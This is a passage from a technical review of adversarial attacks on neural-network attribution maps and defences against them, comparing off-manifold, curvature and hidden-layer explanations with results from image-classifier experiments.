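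For real images, they estimated the manifold with autoencoders and searched for the smallest change that flips the label. Such changes attack the prediction, but they roughly follow the gradient and so indicate its direction.

| Dataset | Share of the change's length along the manifold | Same share for a random direction | Change needed if confined to the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.27 | 0.14 | 3.6 times as large |
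| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 6.2 times as large |
| ImageNet | 0.18 | 0.15 | 5.7 times as large |

The change was only 1% to 3% larger when confined to off-manifold directions than when unrestricted. Such figures follow almost entirely from the first column, though Shamir and colleagues take them as support for their model. If the output were linear near the image and only 0.18 of the gradient's length lay along the manifold, a change confined to the manifold would have to be 1/0.18, or about 5.6, times as large as an unrestricted one. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the share of the gradient's length along the manifold is also close to that of a random direction. The measurements therefore fit a gradient largely unrelated to the manifold at least as well as one that training has turned away from it. They also cover only two classes each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

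The argument also applies to inputs other than images and to hidden activations, which likewise fill only a small part of their space. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem of Anders and colleagues to the hidden layers of language models. However, they found that the off-manifold component carried a good deal of useful information in the trained models they examined. An adversary can overwrite that component, but it is not necessarily noise in a network that has not been manipulated.

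A gradient can be arbitrary without being unstable. The bank's manipulated weights are the same for every applicant, so changing an application cannot change the gradient, however misleading it is. In the network of Melamed and colleagues, the off-manifold component of the gradient at an input is a sum over the active units, so it stays constant until a unit switches on or off. The fact that the data don't constrain the gradient off the manifold directly explains why a party that controls the model can choose its explanations. But the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues altered only the image, and they can succeed only if the gradient also changes sharply between inputs that are very close together.

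## The view that the network's curvature makes attributions change

Ghorbani and colleagues argued that their input attacks succeeded because a network's gradient changes direction quickly between neighbouring points. Others developed this explanation into a theory of curvature, which does not refer to where the data lie.

### How a small step changes the gradient

Each component of the gradient is itself a function of the input, so it has derivatives of its own. The Hessian $H$ is the table of these second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score of component $i$ changes as component $j$ changes. For a small step $\delta$, Taylor expansion gives

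$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

An attacker wants a step $\delta$ that is at right angles to the gradient, so that $\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$ is zero, and that makes $H\delta$ as large as possible. For an ImageNet photograph, that leaves 150,527 dimensions to search.

The function $f(x) = x_1 + 50x_2^2$ has gradient (1, 0) at the point (0, 0), so the gradient attributes the output entirely to the first component. A step of 0.02 in the second component raises the output by only 0.02 but changes the gradient to (1, 2), so the second component's attribution is now twice the first's. Halving the step would halve the change in the gradient but quarter the change in the output, so an attacker can use small steps to change the attribution while barely changing the output.

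ReLU networks need separate treatment because they consist of flat pieces. Within a piece the gradient is constant and the Hessian is zero, so the formula predicts no change at all. The gradient changes only where a hidden unit switches on or off. Consider

$$f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The output is 0.51 at both (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51), but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A ReLU unit's value is zero when it switches on or off, so the output stays continuous, while the gradient gains or loses the unit's whole contribution at once. To account for these jumps, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, treat the second derivative of ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike at zero. Integrating the Hessian along the path from $x$ to $x+\delta$ then gives the correct total change in the gradient,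 because each spike contributes one jump.

Ghorbani and colleagues also argue that high-dimensional inputs make the problem worse. Their simplest model is $S(x) = g(w\cdot x)$, a weighted sum followed by a curved function $g$. The step $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ changes every component's score by the same proportion:

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}.$$

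If $w$ has length 1 and its entries are about equal in size, $\|w\|_1$ is the square root of the number of components. That is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet photograph, so the same cap on each pixel allows a proportional change seven times as large.

However, the model doesn't fully explain the attacks. All the attribution scores grow or shrink together, so the heatmap looks the same after rescaling, which Ghorbani and colleagues apply to their maps. The step is also the one that changes the prediction most. A real attack needs many hidden units with different weights, so that the gradient can change direction. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the step that most changes the gradient with the step that most changes the prediction score for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and they describe the two as orthogonal. They also found CIFAR-10 explanations harder to attack than ImageNet ones,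 as the argument from dimension predicts, but they used a different network for each dataset.

### The founding attacks

Ghorbani and colleagues used three versions of $D$, the measure of change that their attack increases. Here $I(x)$ is the heatmap, made positive and scaled to sum to 1, and $x_t$ is the original image.

$$D(x_t, x) = \begin{cases} -\sum_{i\in B} I(x)_i & \text{top-}k\text{ attack} \\[2pt] \sum_{i\in T} I(x)_i & \text{targeted attack} \\[2pt] \|C(x) - C(x_t)\|_2 & \text{mass-centre attack} \end{cases}$$

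The top-$k$ attack reduces the share of the heatmap held by $B$, the set of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in the original image. The targeted attack picks a region $T$ and increases its share of the heatmap. The mass-centre attack computes the heatmap's centre of mass $C$, the average pixel position weighted by score, and moves it as far as possible from its original position. Each step moves every pixel by 0.5 brightness levels, up or down according to the sign of the derivative of $D$. With a cap of 8 levels out of 255, a pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the cap after 16 of the 300 steps.

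They attacked 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. For the explanations, they used the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference image. Even when they moved every pixel up or down by 8 levels at random, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average for all three methods, compared with about 2% expected by chance. But the overall shape of the heatmap stayed mostly intact under these random changes.

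The top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks reduced the overlap and rank correlation much further than noise did, without changing the label or significantly changing the network's confidence. The mass-centre attack produced the most visible shifts, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack. In one targeted example, the heatmap moved to a cloud above a truck, but the network still labelled the picture "trailer truck".

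Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the heatmap match a picture of their choice. Given a target map $A^*$, they searched for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|A(x') - A^*\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the full list of class outputs. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target and the second holds the outputs still. Nothing in the loss limits the change to the image, but the search starts from the original and the changes turned out to be hard to see.

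Dombrowski and colleagues also needed a smooth stand-in for ReLU during the search, and used softplus,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right),$$

which follows ReLU closely when $\beta$ is large but has a rounded corner. They usually raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search, so that the smooth network gradually approached the real one. After up to 1,500 steps they put the finished image through the original ReLU network.

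In each of 100 runs per method, they took one ImageNet photograph and used another photograph's heatmap as the target. For instance, they made the heatmap for a picture of a dog look like the one for a picture of a cat. The attack worked on VGG-16 for all six methods they tried, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP. No label changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001, so a change in the prediction can't explain the change in the heatmap. They got similar results with three other network architectures.

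### Curvature as a limit on the attack

The theory starts from the set of all inputs that give the same output as $x$. This set is a surface in input space, and the gradient is perpendicular to it at every point. An attacker who holds the output fixed moves along the surface, so the explanation changes direction as fast as the surface bends. In two dimensions, the surface is a curve. If it bends like a circle of radius 0.1, a step of 0.05 along it turns the gradient by about 29 degrees. If the radius is 10, the same step turns the gradient by about 0.3 degrees.

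For a network with softplus units, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that two points $p$ and $q$ on the surface, with gradients $n(p)$ and $n(q)$ scaled to length 1, satisfy

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q) \le \beta\,C\,d(p,q).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, $d(p,q)$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. The theorem requires the gradient to stay well away from zero. The distance along a highly curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between the points, so two nearly identical images can have very different explanations. For ReLU, $\beta$ is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the attack.

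The later paper by Dombrowski and colleagues drops the requirement that the output stay exactly constant. If the Hessian's size is at most $H^*$ everywhere, the gradient cannot change by more than $H^*$ times the length of the path between the two images. The theory covers only gradients, but the attack also succeeded against LRP with rules that do not reduce to a gradient.

### Defences that reduce curvature

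The bound suggests lowering $\beta$. Dombrowski and colleagues use the trained network for predictions but compute the explanation from a copy with softplus units and $\beta$ around 1. This undid their manipulations, and the smoothed explanations were still harder to manipulate when attacks targeted them directly. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

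In the max example, softplus with $\beta = 1$ gives the two components scores of about 0.5025 and 0.4975 before the attack. The attack swaps these scores, which changes the top-ranked component but hardly changes the heatmap. Smoothing therefore protects the values of the scores better than the ranking of nearly tied components.

It is also unclear which network the smoothed heatmap explains. For an input of 0, softplus with $\beta = 1$ outputs 0.69 where ReLU outputs 0, and such differences build up over many layers. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) made this substitution in a trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. The explanations were almost perfectly stable, but they described a network whose accuracy had fallen from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

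Other defences change the training. Dombrowski and colleagues trained networks with softplus from the start, added weight decay, or added a penalty on the Hessian. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) could use an exact Hessian penalty only on three tabular datasets, because computing the whole matrix is usually infeasible. The cheaper way is to draw a random vector $v$, differentiate $v\cdot\nabla f(x)$ once more, and use the fact that

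$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|Hv\|^2 = \|H\|_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian. Combining all three changes gave the most stable explanations on CIFAR-10. The main tests added random noise of 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixel range, however, and a search for the worst step is a much harder test.

A network can have a small Hessian and still produce unstable heatmaps. Dividing all of a network's outputs by ten divides its Hessian by ten, but it doesn't affect the gradient's direction at any input, so that direction changes just as quickly between inputs as before. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) therefore divides the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient. It reports training networks with low values of this ratio and robust gradients, without reducing training accuracy.

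Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, penalise the Hessian's largest eigenvalue $\xi$, the fastest rate at which the gradient changes in any direction. To first order, a step of length $\delta$ changes the gradient by at most $\delta|\xi|$. For ReLU networks they approximate the Hessian of the training loss by

$$\tilde H = W\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\right)W^\top,$$

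where the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores and $p$ lists the class probabilities. This matrix describes only the curvature that arises when the last step turns scores into probabilities. It leaves out the jumps where units switch, although those are the reason that a ReLU network's class scores have unstable gradients. A network can also shrink it by becoming more confident: with two classes, going from 50% to 99% certainty makes the middle factor 25 times smaller.

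The penalty still helped against real attacks. Wang and colleagues attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images with the top-$k$ attack at caps of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels, and reported the area under each curve. The averages below, for input times gradient, are their areas divided by 3, the width of the range on their logarithmic scale. Cosine distance is 0 for maps that point the same way and 1 for unrelated ones.

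| Training | Rank correlation | Cosine distance | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.23 | not reported | not reported |
| Eigenvalue penalty | 0.74 | 0.15 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | 0.67 | 0.18 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| Robust attribution regularisation | 0.92 | 0.04 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

The method in the last row comes from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, it looks for the nearby image $x'$ that changes the attribution most, and it minimises

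$$\ell(x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')\big\|,$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss and $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$ divides the change in loss between the two images among the pixels. If one pixel raises the loss by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the total change is zero, but the norm still registers both. Replacing the norm by a plain sum, with $\lambda = 1$, turns the objective into adversarial training, which would miss this case. That is Chen and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial training gives some control over explanations, but only weak control.

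For one photograph of a flower, an attack left 0.1% of the top 1,000 pixels in place on an ordinary network and 58.8% on a network trained with this objective. Chen and colleagues report consistent improvements over adversarial training on four datasets, which did not include CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues found training on CIFAR-10 slow and sensitive to the initial weights, so the 49.5% in the table may reflect a failure to train the network properly. Either way, the network gets half its training images wrong, so it is not a useful example of stable explanation.

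The objective can also use attributions to hidden-layer units instead of pixels. It is only loosely related to curvature, because it makes the gradients of the loss small between $x$ and $x'$ but does not directly prevent them from changing direction.

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, needs no retraining. Wang and colleagues show that it is the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the network. If the output is at most $F$ in size and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, that gradient changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance between inputs. On 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, averaging over normally distributed noise cut the mean cosine distance under the top-$k$ attack from 0.31 to 0.16, and averaging over uniform noise cut it to 0.14. As with softplus, the drawback is that the heatmap describes the blurred network rather than the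 original.

### Lower curvature from a higher learning rate

Penalties on derivatives are expensive. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that ordinary training already reduces curvature if the learning rate is high enough. Their argument begins with the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. Suppose there is a single weight $w$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$, so that $a$ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $w$ by

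$$w - \eta a w = (1 - \eta a)\,w.$$

The weight converges only if $\eta a < 2$. Training can therefore settle in valleys with a curvature $a$ of up to 400 at a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.005, but only up to 4 at a rate of 0.5. Mehrpanah and colleagues compare these two learning rates on ResNet-50. For networks with many weights, they use an earlier result for squared-error loss, that the total curvature is at most about $2/\eta$ where training is stable.

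The next step carries this over to the inputs. The first layer multiplies its weights $W$ by the input $x$. A change in the weights alters the result by $\Delta W\,x$, and a change in the input alters it by $W\,\Delta x$. An output that hardly responds to changes in the weights therefore cannot respond strongly to changes in the input, unless the weights are large compared with the input. Combining the two bounds gives, on average over the data,

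$$\lambda_{\max}(G_x) \le \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta)}{c} \le \frac{2}{c\,\eta}.$$

$G_\theta$ and $G_x$ approximate the Hessians of the loss with respect to the weights and the inputs. The term $c$ compares the size of each layer's signal with the size of its weights and its sensitivity to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues assume that training has nearly converged and that $c$ does not fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the second assumption on a three-layer network trained on MNIST.

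They conclude that a higher learning rate lowers input curvature, but the inequalities show only that it lowers the upper bound on that curvature. A network trained at the low rate might have curvature far below its own bound. They also prove that the gap between the curvature and its bound narrows as the learning rate rises, but this does not rule out that possibility. $G_x$ also has the same form as Wang and colleagues' matrix and omits the same jumps. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

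Those experiments used ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, an image transformer, both trained from scratch on Imagenette, a small ten-class version of ImageNet. The transformer became unstable when all its layers shared one high learning rate, so its last layer was given a learning rate ten times lower than the rest. To make the comparison fair, training stopped at the same training loss for each method. Sensitivity is the largest distance an attack achieved between explanations scaled to length 1, minus a small penalty for changing the outputs. A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees between the explanations, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

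| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |

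The high learning rate did about as well as the gradient penalty, which took roughly four times as long to train. The high learning rate also reduced ResNet-50's sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.05 for Grad-CAM and from 0.10 to 0.05 for Integrated Gradients. The results on smaller datasets were mixed. On CIFAR-10, a smaller ResNet's sensitivity fell from 0.35 to 0.24 for the plain gradient but rose from 0.11 to 0.14 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.06 to 0.13 for DeepLIFT. A small transformer trained on STL10, which has few labelled images, barely improved.

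The attack may also have been too weak. Mehrpanah and colleagues compute attributions for the logarithm of the class probability, whose second derivatives are not zero even in a ReLU network, so they could attack without switching to softplus. But those derivatives don't account for the jumps in the gradient where ReLUs switch on or off, and they nearly vanish when the network is confident. The attack also ran for only 10 steps, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues used 300. An attack that used softplus and more steps would show how much of the gain is real.

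### Why the gain often fails to reach attention weights

Many users of transformers read the attention weights as importance scores, which gives them another kind of explanation. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and each layer computes attention weights that determine how much information each patch passes on. The softmax function makes these weights positive and scales them to add up to 1.

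Mehrpanah and colleagues show that the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, limits how far an attack can move them. With two patches, perfectly even weights of (0.5, 0.5) have the highest possible entropy. If a layer can produce only such weights, an attack cannot move them at all. If it can also produce weights with zero entropy, an attack could in principle move them from (1, 0) to (0, 1). More generally, let $E$ be the lowest entropy the layer can reach, and let $S(E)$ be the set of all weightings with entropy of at least $E$. The weights before and after an attack both lie in $S(E)$, so

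$$\|A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}\| \le \max_{A,B\,\in\,S(E)}\|A - B\|.$$

Raising $E$ removes weightings from the set, so the right-hand side cannot grow. A high learning rate enlarges the matrices that produce the attention weights, which lowers $E$ and gives the attacker more weightings to choose from. The same training that makes the gradient more stable can therefore make the attention weights less stable.

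This result is again an upper bound. It does not prove that any attack reaches the bound, or that a high learning rate must make attention less stable. The evidence for the learning rate's effect is experimental. The table gives the sensitivity at the low and then the high learning rate. Rollout and flow are two ways of tracing attention through successive layers. The last column gives results with softmax replaced by an attention function whose weights need not add up to 1.

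| Score | Softmax, Imagenette | Softmax, CIFAR-10 | No normalisation, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's weights | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.91 → 0.00 | 0.47 → 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.34 | 0.09 → 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 → 0.35 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.29 → 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
| Weights combined with gradients | 0.03 → 0.04 | 1.01 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 1.01 |

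On Imagenette with softmax, the high learning rate improved none of the five scores and made three of them much worse. The average entropy fell from 5.26 to 5.03, out of a maximum of 5.27, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, however, three of the five scores became more stable. The sensitivity of the last layer's weights fell from 0.91 to zero while the average entropy stayed at 4.1588, so average entropy cannot explain that change.

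Removing the normalisation made the high learning rate helpful again for three scores on Imagenette. But the last layer's weights were still more than twice as sensitive as they were in the ordinary softmax network, and the benefit appeared with only one of the activation functions tried. Mehrpanah and colleagues present the change as a way to test their explanation, not as a finished defence.

### How to tell the two accounts apart

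The two accounts are compatible. Anders and colleagues could choose the off-manifold slopes freely at every data point, so they could also choose how quickly those slopes vary between points, which is part of the Hessian. The data therefore allow high curvature, and an input attack exploits whatever curvature training has produced.

Each account also covers cases that the other does not. Smoothing a network does not protect against an owner like the bank, whose manipulated loan formula has no curvature to reduce. If the data fill the whole input space, there are no off-manifold directions, but the gradient can still turn sharply wherever the correct answer changes quickly, so input attacks remain possible.

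The success of the defences does not settle which account better describes real input attacks. Weight decay, for example, lowers the bound on curvature but also shrinks the random off-manifold weights left over from initialisation. A better test would take the change in the gradient under attack, $\Delta = \nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)$, and measure it separately along and away from the manifold:

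$$r_{\text{tangent}} = \frac{\|P\Delta\|}{\|P\,\nabla f(x)\|}, \qquad r_{\text{off}} = \frac{\|(I-P)\Delta\|}{\|(I-P)\,\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

Dividing by the size of the original component is essential because nearly all directions in image space lie off the manifold. Without it, even a random change would appear almost entirely off-manifold. If $r_{\text{off}}$ is large and $r_{\text{tangent}}$ is close to zero, the instability comes from the part of the gradient that the data do not determine, and projecting the explanation onto the manifold should remove it. If the two ratios are about equal, the gradient is changing as much along the manifold as off it, relative to the original size of each component. Projection would then leave the explanation as unstable as before, and only a smoother network would help. None of the attack experiments described here measured these ratios.

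## The view that attributing to features gives more stable explanations

The off-manifold and curvature accounts both describe gradients with respect to the input, but many researchers compute attributions at a hidden layer instead. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) applies DeepLIFT and SmoothGrad at a hidden layer because, at the input, some attribution methods give similar heatmaps for trained and untrained networks, and the others tend to be noisy. Noise is a different problem from attack, but three properties of hidden layers give some reason to expect attributions there to be harder to attack as well.

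### Fewer layers above the feature

When an attacker changes $x$ to $x + \delta$, the change in the input gradient has two parts:

$$\Delta\nabla f = J_\varphi(x)^\top\,\Delta\nabla h \;+\; (\Delta J_\varphi)^\top\,\nabla h(\varphi(x+\delta)).$$

$\Delta$ means the value after the attack minus the value before it. The first part is the change in the hidden units' scores, propagated down to the pixels. The second part comes from changes in the lower layers' Jacobian and does not affect the hidden units' scores. In the two-pixel network at the start, where one rate rose from 3 to 5, only the second part contributed.

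Leaving out layers could remove a great deal of instability. According to the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the number of places where a ReLU network's gradient jumps grows exponentially with depth in the worst case. In the review's example, the VGG-16 network scored each frame of a video of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself.

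However, the attacker changes the input, and the lower layers can turn a small step in $x$ into a large step in $z$. Suppose every layer of a network has one input and computes

$$T(z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - \tfrac{1}{2}),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $z$ goes from 0 to 1. With ten such layers, the slope of the output changes sign 1,023 times between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Now let $h$ be the top two layers. As a function of $z$, the slope of $h$ changes sign only 3 times. But the lower eight layers sweep $z$ across its whole range 256 times, so as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 the hidden unit's score changes sign 3 × 256 = 768 times. Moving the attribution past eight of the ten layers has removed only a quarter of the sign changes.

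Trained networks need not fold their inputs like this. Still, the depth argument is secure only when $h$ is close to linear, and attributions can then be stable because they carry little information about the image. If $h$ is a single linear layer, the gradient at the hidden units is just the layer's weights, so no attack on the input can change it, but it is also the same for every image. ResNet-18 has a similar problem because its last convolutional layer feeds into an average over all positions. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that every position then gets an equal share of the gradient, so the gradient cannot show where in the image the evidence was. Multiplying the gradient by the activations restores that information, but the attacker can change the activations.

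### Less cancellation and more averaging

Achtibat and colleagues describe a pixel heatmap as a superposition of many processes inside the network. Such sums can be fragile. If a pixel contributes +5.0 through one channel and −4.9 through another, its score is 0.1. An attack that weakens the first contribution by 4%, to 4.8, changes the score to −0.1. Separate channel scores would show one contribution shrinking slightly, whereas the heatmap shows the pixel switching from evidence for the class to evidence against it. Scoring channels reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a channel's score is also a sum over many paths through the layers above.

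Averaging over positions should also help against independent errors, but an attacker's changes are not independent. Grad-CAM, on the VGG network, averages each channel's gradient over 14 × 14 = 196 positions. If each position has an independent error of about 0.1, the average has an error of about 0.1/√196, or 0.007. If an attack instead raises the gradient by 0.1 at every position, the average also rises by 0.1. Similarly, Ghorbani and colleagues' mass-centre attack moved the whole input heatmap, whereas random noise left its overall shape mostly intact.

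VGG networks use max pooling, which, unlike averaging, keeps only the largest activation in each small window and passes the whole gradient to it. Rao and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern in the gradients at VGG11's last convolutional layer and traced it to max pooling. When two activations in a window are almost equal, a tiny change can move the whole gradient from one to the other, as in the earlier example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$.

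### Fewer undetermined directions

Anders and colleagues proved that a model's owner can bring the mean squared error between the explanation and a target down to at most $d/D$. The same reasoning can apply to $h$ in activation space. For data on a 10-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 inputs, the bound at the input is 10/1,024, or about 0.01. If $\varphi$ maps the data to a 10-dimensional surface in a layer of 64 units, and the owner changes only $h$, the bound rises to 10/64, or about 0.16, and the number of undetermined directions falls from 1,014 to 54.

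This illustrative calculation comes from the theorem, not from an experiment. It is also weaker evidence of safety than the two numbers suggest, because the bound is only an upper limit on the adversary's error. A larger bound allows the manipulation to miss its target by more but does not guarantee a miss. The bank in the loan example had only one undetermined direction and could still hide its discrimination.

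The surface may also have fewer than 10 dimensions in the hidden layer, since a classifier can discard details that do not affect the label, such as the slant of a digit. If only 4 dimensions remain, the bound is 4/64, or 0.06. If $\varphi$ maps every image of a class to a single point, no dimensions remain and the bound is zero. The data then do not constrain the gradient of $h$ at those points, so the owner can set the hidden units' scores to anything. The theorem also requires a smooth surface, but ReLU layers can crease it.

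Real hidden layers are often not narrow in any case. The table applies the bound to VGG-16. It uses 43, the highest estimate of ImageNet's dimension by Pope and colleagues, and assumes that all 43 dimensions survive.

| Where the attribution stops | Number of components | Bound $d/D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 150,528 | 0.0003 |
| First convolutional layer | 3,211,264 | 0.00001 |
| Last convolutional layer | 100,352 | 0.0004 |
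| Last convolutional layer, one average per channel | 512 | 0.08 |

The argument supports attributing to the input rather than to the first convolutional layer. At the last convolutional layer, the bound is almost the same as at the input unless one averages over positions.

The width of the hidden layer matters even less for input attacks, because an attacker can still alter every pixel when the explanation scores only 64 units. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* attributes adversarial examples partly to the large number of pixels, whose small individual effects add up. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) argues that smaller spaces can be more vulnerable. In networks that first predict human-named concepts and then compute the label from them, the concept space has fewer dimensions than the input but is sparser, and the survey concludes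 that it is more susceptible to attack. These attacks alter concept values to change the label rather than the explanation, but they suggest that having few dimensions does not protect a model when each one strongly affects the output.

### An adversarial test of concept regions

The most direct experimental support comes from Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*. TCAV's single direction per concept works well only if a flat boundary separates images with the concept from images without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar allow a curved boundary, so the concept becomes a region. Their score for a class and a concept is the share of the class's images whose activations fall inside the region:

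$$\mathrm{TCAR}_{k,c} = \frac{\text{number of images of class } k \text{ with } \varphi(x) \text{ in the region for } c}{\text{number of images of class } k}.$$

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the scores on a small convolutional network for MNIST, at a layer just below the output. The concepts were loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature, and they defined each concept's region with 200 images with the concept and 200 without it. The digit determines the correct score. Every 8 has a loop, for instance, so the score for 8 and loops should be 1. They compared the scores with the correct ones across all pairs of digits and concepts. They then replaced some of the test images with adversarial versions, changing each pixel by less than 0.1 to shift the network's prediction as far as possible.

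| Share of test images attacked | Correlation with the right answers |
|---|---|
| 0% to 20% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.97 |
| 70% | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.90 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the explanations are robust to adversarial perturbations in this setting. They also replaced the backgrounds of bird photographs with random scenes, which lowered the correlation for a larger network only from 0.86 to 0.82, although no adversary chose those backgrounds.

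These results are weaker evidence about attribution than they look. The attack targeted the prediction, and one targeting the concept scores could have distorted them more. Crabbé and van der Schaar also do not report how many predictions the attack changed. Each score covers all the test images of a digit, so images that leave the region can offset others that enter it. Some changes in the scores also do not lower the correlation. If the right answers for four pairs are 1, 1, 0 and 0, scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 still correlate perfectly with them.

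A more basic problem is that the formula does not contain $h$. It measures whether the lower layers detect a concept, so a network that detected loops but did not use them would get the same score as one that relied on them. TCAV's formula includes the gradient of $h$, which an attack on a concept attribution would try to change. Crabbé and van der Schaar did not attack TCAV or any pixel heatmap in this test, so the test does not compare feature-level and input-level attributions.

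They also prove that, with a suitable choice of classifier, the explanations depend only on the distances between activations, so changes that preserve those distances leave the explanations exactly the same. For example, the model's owner could rotate the activation space and undo the rotation in the next layer, which would change the individual units' scores but not the concept regions' explanations. The guarantee does not cover stretching the space along one axis, because that changes the distances.

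*GCAV* (2025), which combines concept vectors from several layers into one, also provides evidence in favour of concepts. In a test on the concept "dotted" in GoogLeNet, the combined vector withstood an attack on the concept pictures better than vectors from single layers. The proposed explanation is that an attack on one layer has less effect when other layers also contribute. Pixel heatmaps do not use concept pictures, so this attack cannot be used to compare their stability with that of concept vectors.

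### What changes when methods share a layer

People who prefer Grad-CAM to input gradients often point to its cleaner maps. Rao and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because Grad-CAM usually explains only the layers above the last convolutional layer, while an input gradient explains the whole network. They therefore cut each network at several depths, treated the layers below each cut as preprocessing, and applied every method to the layers above it.

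Their 2022 experiments used 11 attribution methods on two ImageNet networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. They arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. For each class in the grid, a good heatmap should highlight the photograph of that class. They measured this by the share of positive attribution inside the correct photograph $x_i$:

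$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}.$$

$A^+(p)$ is the score of pixel $p$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the four photographs receive total positive scores of 30, 10, 5 and 5, and the first is correct, its localisation score is 30/50 = 0.6. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 attributions per method in each setting, at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

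At the input, the gradient methods placed positive scores outside the correct photograph nearly as often as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did badly at the input, where its median score was below that of a uniform map. Much of its apparent advantage therefore came from the layer, not the formula. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extended the comparison to seven networks and every depth, and found the same trends.

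The extension also tested LRP. When its rules passed on only positive contributions, LRP localised well at every layer, including the input. When they gave positive contributions little or no extra weight, it localised poorly at the input. Rao and colleagues explain that the successful rules preserve the signs of the final layer's scores down to the pixels. The map is cleaner because it leaves out negative contributions from the layers in between, which are also part of the network's computation.

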